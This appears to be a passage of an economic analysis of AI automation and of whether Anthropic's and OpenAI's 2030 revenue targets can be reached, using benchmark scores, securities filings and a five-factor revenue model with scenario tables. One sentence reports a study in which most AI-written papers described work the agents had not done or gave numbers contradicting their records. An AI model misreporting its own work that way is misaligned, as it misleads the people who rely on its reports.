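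Andy Hall, a political scientist, said in January 2026 that AI was coming for the empirical social sciences "like a freight train". He gave no deadline, but he has since tested part of the prediction. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. The empirical task that had impressed Hall in January now seemed almost trivial. So far, the prediction has held up better for carrying out research than for deciding what to research.

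A page on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs "by 2027". If that means by the start of 2027, the deadline is weeks away and AI looks very unlikely to meet it. A miss wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because a 25% chance of success implies a 75% chance of a miss.

The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035 and that roughly 11 million workers, about 7% of American workers, may need new occupations (Estrada, 2026). Even a forecast of very extensive automation can therefore imply that most people stay in their occupations and do different work.

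Forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work people do, are a poor substitute because they change so much. FutureSearch describes how the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026. Forecasts that change with each year's news are not much use for predicting 2030, even though experts are right to revise them when the evidence changes.

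### Tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, scores on well-defined tests will increasingly overstate how much of a job AI can do.

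Mathematics is a good example of verifiable work. During testing, Fable 5.2 and its sister model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Formalizing a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step, and an AI can use those checks to find and correct its own mistakes.

Kapoor and other researchers tested the opposite kind of work by giving an AI system the research questions behind two new machine learning papers. Huxiu reports that the system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments and wrote plausible literature reviews, but it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't abandon methods that failed and left much of its time and computing unused. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored its work 2 out of 6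 and 1 out of 6.

Two papers are a very small sample, and some experts thought a stricter scaffold would have solved part of the problem. Larger tests have since given similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents each write 15 papers following up on work by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the original technique's gains.

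Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, even though no computer program can check whether a client will like an animated advertisement. AI can evidently make fast progress on work that needs human judgment, at least when a brief explains what the client wants. The hardest part of open-ended work may be deciding what to do, which would explain why Hall and Myers found that AI was better at designing studies than at choosing research questions. They also mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. If those analyses are right, the gap may already be closing in some fields.

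Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes Import AI, expects much faster change. Clark accepts that people will invent new tasks and use AI themselves, but thinks AI is gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are finding new advantages over it. Clark also thinks organizations with few or no people will probably take over parts of the economy by outcompeting people who don't use AI. Anthropic would benefit from such a change, but the argument partly answers the objection about slow organizations, because new firms have no established practices to change.

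This answer applies more to some kinds of work than others. Two people with AI agents could open a design studio tomorrow and compete on price, but they couldn't open a hospital or skip a clinical trial, however good their agents were. Fast automation is therefore most plausible in lightly regulated work that clients buy one project at a time, which is also the kind of work the Remote Labor Index tests.

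## From replaced wages to AI company revenue in 2030

Even if AI can do most digital work that comes with clear instructions by 2030, its developers will earn only part of what buyers now pay people to do that work. Their revenue depends on how much of the work buyers give to AI, how much buyers pay for the AI, and how much of that payment goes to other companies. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures any of these.

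### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and expect

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 26 October (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing a week later added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than in the previous six months combined. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

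OpenAI's figures come from press reports and are less certain. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) puts its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at nearly $50 billion in September and says OpenAI expects $70 billion by the end of December. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) describes the year-end figure as an effort to calm investors. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The 2030 target comes from a company presentation that the Financial Times obtained.

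The table's 2030 figure for Anthropic is Goldman Sachs's forecast of about $685 billion in revenue, including $586 billion from businesses (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Goldman was helping to sell Anthropic's shares at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Anthropic itself reportedly forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The table also includes Goldman's figures for earlier years, from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026), and a projection for OpenAI that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* calls unverified.

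| Company | Period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Actual |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.3 billion | Actual |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $52 billion | Goldman forecast |
| Anthropic | 2027 | $136 billion | Goldman forecast |
| Anthropic | 2028 | $190–200 billion | Reported company forecast |
| Anthropic | 2029 | $442 billion | Goldman forecast |
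| Anthropic | 2030 | $685 billion | Goldman forecast |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $36 billion | Reported company forecast |
| OpenAI | 2027 | $105 billion | Unverified projection |
| OpenAI | 2030 | $350 billion | Reported company target |

OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 77% a year from 2026 to reach its target, and Anthropic by about 91% to match Goldman's forecast. Both have recently grown much faster, but from a far smaller base. Stanciuc reports that the research firm New Constructs valued all of Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, about a fifth of the revenue Goldman forecasts for 2030 alone.

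### How much of today's revenue replaces labor

Anthropic's revenue by customer size is limited evidence of how much labor AI has replaced. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and provided 74% of revenue, according to Sacra, a company that researches private businesses. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The large customers spent an average of $2.2 million each, enough to pay 24 engineers $90,000 a year. The figures don't show whether these companies then hired fewer engineers or gave better tools to the ones they had.

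Layoffs can be used to estimate roughly how much AI developers earn from replacing workers. US companies attributed about 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. At $90,000 per job, those jobs paid about $9 billion a year. If AI took over all of that work, employers paid 20% of the old salaries for it, and half of that reached AI developers, the developers would earn $0.9 billion a year. That is less than 1% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion, which is the sum of four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's September rate.

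That leaves out positions that employers decided not to fill, freelancers whom clients stopped hiring, and workers outside the United States. If these added up to nine times the announced cuts, the share would still be only about 8%. Less than 10% is therefore a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Much of the uncertainty comes from software. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit Claude Code with much of Anthropic's commercial success. Some of Claude Code's revenue comes from replaced labor if its buyers would otherwise have hired more engineers, but only the buyers could know that, and they may not have worked it out.

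### Five factors between wages and revenue

The labor-replacing revenue of all model developers together is the product of five factors:

revenue = *W* × *a* × *h* × *f* × *d*

| Factor | Meaning | Assumption | Evidence from the tests |
|---|---|---:|---|
| *W* | Annual wages for the work in scope | $3 trillion | A rough total from GDPval |
| *a* | Share of that work, by wages, that AI can do acceptably | 40% | GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, imperfectly |
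| *h* | Share of the doable work that buyers hand to AI instead of a person | 25% | Very little |
| *f* | AI price as a fraction of the wages replaced | 20% | Running costs, but not what buyers would pay |
| *d* | Share of the price that reaches the model developer | 50% | None |

Under these assumptions, AI could do work worth $1.2 trillion in wages, and buyers would give it $300 billion of that work. They would pay $60 billion for the AI, of which model developers would receive $30 billion. That is about a quarter of Anthropic and OpenAI's current annualized revenue from all sources.

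The $3 trillion is the total US pay in GDPval's 44 occupations, including pay for a lot of work that isn't digital. But it understates the whole market because it leaves out other occupations and countries.

The 40% assumption is close to Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but that score mostly reflects design and media work. If GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval applied to the whole $3 trillion instead, the result would be $64 billion. Neither score is weighted by wages, so neither is a precise value for *a*.

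The tests are only indirect evidence of the share of work that buyers will hand over to AI. A pass rate above break-even gives buyers a reason to try AI, but they may still hold back. Anthropic warns in its filing that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and that human reviewers may not keep up with agents (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A bank might therefore keep paying people for work that AI could do well.

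The developer's share of the price depends on who else is involved in the sale. A law firm might buy contract review from a software company, which buys access to Claude from a cloud provider, and both companies keep part of what the law firm pays. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic's annualized figures before the filing counted the full value of these sales, including the partner's share, which makes comparisons with other companies difficult.

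### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one factor and leaves the other four at their starting values.

| Factor changed | Low value | Revenue | High value | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wages in scope | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Share AI can do | 20% | $15 billion | 90% | $68 billion |
| Share handed over | 5% | $6 billion | 75% | $90 billion |
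| Price as a fraction of wages | 1% | $1.5 billion | 50% | $75 billion |
| Developer's share | 25% | $15 billion | 90% | $54 billion |

Raising the share of work AI can do from 40% to 90% would be a huge technical achievement, but it would add only $38 billion a year, about a ninth of OpenAI's 2030 target. Raising any one of the four percentages to 100% would still leave revenue below $200 billion. The price has the widest plausible range, and a price of 1% of wages would cut revenue by 95%.

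The four starting percentages multiply to 1%, so developers receive one cent for every dollar of wages in scope. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market" exceeds $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. A company's total addressable market is the revenue it would have if it captured its entire market. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that Anthropic can frame this as the value of all the labor its models might replace. Treating that value as revenue sets all four percentages to 100%. At the starting 1%, $30 trillion of labor would produce $300 billion in revenue.

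### Combinations that would reach the targets

Labor replacement alone can reach the 2030 figures only if several factors rise together. The $10 trillion in the table is a round assumption for digital work worldwide, including occupations outside GDPval.

| Scenario | Wages | AI can do | Handed over | Price | Developer's share | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting example | $3 trillion | 40% | 25% | 20% | 50% | $30 billion |
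| OpenAI's target, US only | $3 trillion | 90% | 75% | 30% | 60% | $365 billion |
| OpenAI's target, worldwide | $10 trillion | 70% | 50% | 20% | 50% | $350 billion |
| Goldman's forecast for Anthropic | $10 trillion | 90% | 60% | 25% | 50% | $675 billion |
| High automation, cheap AI | $10 trillion | 90% | 60% | 2% | 50% | $54 billion |
| A quarter of OpenAI's target | $3 trillion | 60% | 40% | 20% | 60% | $86 billion |

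In the US-only scenario, employers stop paying two thirds of all wages in GDPval's occupations within about four years. This would be an economic upheaval with few precedents, yet it would provide enough revenue for only one of the two companies. The worldwide scenario would disrupt each country less, but an essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the leading developers' products suit only the top 15% of the global AI market. In the rest of the market, wages are lower and buyers have more reason to choose a cheap model.

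OpenAI's target and Goldman's forecast add up to slightly more than $1 trillion. At a price of 20% and a developer's share of 50%, earning that from labor replacement would require replacing more than $10 trillion in wages, which is all the wages in the worldwide scope. That would leave no revenue from replaced labor for Google, Chinese developers or anyone else. The two figures are therefore very unlikely to both come true through labor replacement at these prices.

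The last scenario is much less extreme. If OpenAI earned three quarters of its target from other sources, it would need about $86 billion from replaced labor. AI would replace work that accounts for $720 billion of annual US wages, or 24% of the $3 trillion, and OpenAI would have to receive all the resulting revenue that went to AI developers.

In the "cheap AI" scenario, AI replaces labor worth $5.4 trillion in wages, the same amount as in the scenario for Goldman's forecast. Developers earn less than a tenth as much, however, and the difference goes to buyers.

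### Competition and the price of AI work

AI companies usually charge by the token, so the price of a job has no fixed relation to the wage of the person who used to do it. GPT-5's attempts at GDPval tasks cost about 76 cents each and won 39% of the time, so each win cost about $2, or half a percent of the cost of the expert's work. GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated office workdays cost $3.34 per success, or about 1% of the pay of someone who earns $300 a day. Long design projects cost more. If each Fable 5.2 attempt at a Remote Labor Index project cost $50, an accepted project would cost $121, or 20% of a $600 fee.

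A developer with no competitors could charge far more than half a percent of the wages its AI replaced in office work. Given GDPval's review costs and GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, AI could cost up to 72% of those wages before a buyer would be better off hiring a person. Competition largely determines where the price falls between these limits. At half a percent, the starting example would produce less than $1 billion a year in revenue.

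Suppose the best model passes a share *p*₁ of jobs and costs *c*₁ per attempt, while a rival passes *p*₂ and costs *c*₂. A person redoes every failure for *H*, and checking costs the same for both models. The better model is worth its higher price only if

*c*₁ − *c*₂ < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H*

The right-hand side is what the buyer saves by having a person redo fewer failed projects. Fable 5.2 passed 20.5 percentage points more Remote Labor Index projects than GPT-6 Astra, so on a $600 project a buyer could pay up to $123 more per attempt for Fable 5.2. This large premium is possible only while Fable 5.2 keeps its lead.

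Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put the most pressure on prices. Many cloud companies can sell access to the same model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. Kimi completed 43.4% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 45.9% for the leading model.

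The table shows how much more a leader could charge than a rival three months behind, if both improved as fast as the top Remote Labor Index scores did over the past year.

| Leader's pass rate | Rival's pass rate | Largest price difference per attempt on a $600 project |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 31% | $114 |
| 80% | 64% | $94 |
| 90% | 80% | $59 |
| 98% | 96% | $14 |

The leader's advantage shrinks as AI gets close to completing everything, because the rival soon completes nearly everything too. The price of AI can therefore fall as the automation rate rises. Open-weight models that lag by three months on general benchmarks could be further behind on 3D models or animation. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that nobody notices in time. A builder who might lose $7,800 over a misplaced wall would pay extra for even a small gain in reliability.

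Prices are already under pressure. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to its amended filing. Without them, revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion. OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to compete with Anthropic and with cheap open-weight models, according to 鲍. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. Brunicki also expects pressure on Anthropic from specialized models that companies build on open-source systems.

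The buyer may not keep the saving either. If every design studio starts using cheap AI, competition will push down their prices, and much of the saving will go to their clients.

### Why prices could stay high

Prices fall towards running costs only if there is enough computing power to meet demand, and currently there isn't. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). According to the filing, this capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Open-weight models need similar chips, so a shortage makes them more expensive to run too. If the shortage lasts until 2030, developers could charge what the keenest buyers will pay.

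But scarcity also lets the owners of chips and data centers charge more. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of the short-term capacity. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. High prices for AI work can therefore bring a developer plenty of revenue but little profit. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If it and its competitors build too much, the shortage could become a surplus and prices could fall quickly.

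Customers seem willing to pay for the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models were less competitive, and expects growth to recover. If that explanation is right, better models bring in more money, but customers leave within months when a competitor catches up, so a company would have to keep regaining the lead until 2030.

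DeLong, in *(SEMI-)CROSSPOST*, is more optimistic about Anthropic's position. DeLong argues that the company profits because the cost of running models has collapsed while businesses are reluctant to give up agents that do useful work. A company that has connected an agent to its files, trained its staff and designed its quality checks around one model won't switch for a small discount. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Customers who were eager to leave would be unlikely to increase their spending that much, though the increase mostly reflects growing use during a boom.

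If SemiAnalysis is right that AI's value is concentrated in a few fields, developers may also be able to charge premium prices in those fields while competing hard for ordinary office work.

Cheaper work could also create new demand. If the price of a floor plan fell from $200 to $20, people would have to order ten times as many to keep total spending the same. Such an increase seems possible for pictures of redesigned bathrooms, which many homeowners would enjoy but few would pay an architect to make. It seems much less likely for payroll, because a lower price doesn't give a company more payroll to process. Revenue from new demand would count towards the companies' targets, but the formula excludes it because no one earned wages for that work before.

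### Did low scores in 2025 make the targets unreachable?

The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects in 2025. This low rate would show that AI companies' targets were unreachable only if scores stayed low, the projects represented the work the companies were selling, and the companies had to replace people to reach their targets.

The assumption about scores proved wrong within a year. The index's projects were also a poor guide to sales, because they leave out most writing and include little software development. In the third quarter of 2026, the best published score on the index was still about 16%, yet Anthropic earned $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, so it can't have needed a high automation rate to earn that much.

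Some skeptics had better arguments. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called OpenAI's $129 billion target for 2029 a "fantasy" because revenue would have to more than double every year for five years, starting from less than $4 billion in 2024. So far OpenAI is ahead of that pace, since doubling twice would have brought revenue to about $16 billion in 2026 and it expects $36 billion. From there, revenue needs to grow only 53% a year to reach the 2029 target, but the 2030 target of $350 billion is much harder to reach.

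### Do high scores in 2026 make the targets safe?

Fable 5.2's score removes one reason to doubt the targets. For the inference that "high rates in 2026 show them to be safe" to hold, all of the following also have to be true:

1. AI's success on the tests carries over to most of the paid work in scope.
2. Buyers hand over a large share of that work.
3. They pay a substantial fraction of the wages they save.
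4. Enough of that money reaches Anthropic and OpenAI, despite competition from each other and everyone else.

The test scores support the claim about paid work mainly for projects with a clear brief. Franzen reports that Anthropic, in its filing, anticipates millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks, but the tests provide little evidence about whether a buyer could trust one for that long.

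Buyers will probably hand over more work as pass rates rise, but it is unclear how quickly. The claim about price is even weaker, because when one company's scores rise, its competitors' scores often rise a few months later, which tends to make AI cheaper. A score of 95% in 2030 would rule out only the rows of the scenario table that assume AI can do less.

Investing in these companies would be risky even if they reached the revenue targets. Goldman's analysts expect Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on computing by 2030, and don't expect it to have positive free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, until that year. OpenAI expects negative free cash flow of $278 billion over five years. Both companies would depend on outside money or accumulated cash for much of that time, and if prices fell, they would already have committed to much of the spending.

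### Reaching the targets without replacing anyone

The strongest reply to both inferences is that AI companies don't have to replace workers to earn this much. They can sell tools to people who keep their jobs, as they mostly seem to do now. Suppose that $8 trillion of the $10 trillion in wages in scope worldwide goes to workers who use AI. If their employers spend an amount equal to 5% of those wages on AI, and developers receive 90% of that spending, developers would earn $360 billion. For a worker on $60,000, the AI would cost $3,000 a year, and the employer would break even if it saved two hours of a 40-hour week.

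Such a saving looks achievable. Patwardhan and colleagues' estimates imply that trying GPT-5 first and reviewing its work would save 15% of the cost of GDPval's tasks, although those tasks are only part of a job. Under the same assumptions, businesses would have to spend about 8% of pay on AI to reach Goldman's forecast of $586 billion in revenue from businesses. Software companies might well spend that much on AI for their engineers, but it is harder to imagine employers doing so for concierges or rental clerks.

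Consumers could also contribute revenue. Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers, some of which are small businesses, paid an average of about $230 in the year to September. Goldman expects roughly $100 billion in 2030 from customers other than businesses, which would take about 435 million people paying that average. OpenAI would need 1.5 billion such customers to reach its whole target, so consumers alone are unlikely to be enough.

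Competition limits the price of AI tools just as it limits the price of AI that replaces workers. An employer who saves two hours a week with a $3,000 AI has good reason to switch to a $300 one that saves almost as much time. Revenue from tools can grow while automation rates are still low, because the AI doesn't need to be good enough to work alone. Tools can still reduce employment, since a firm whose drafters work faster may need fewer of them.
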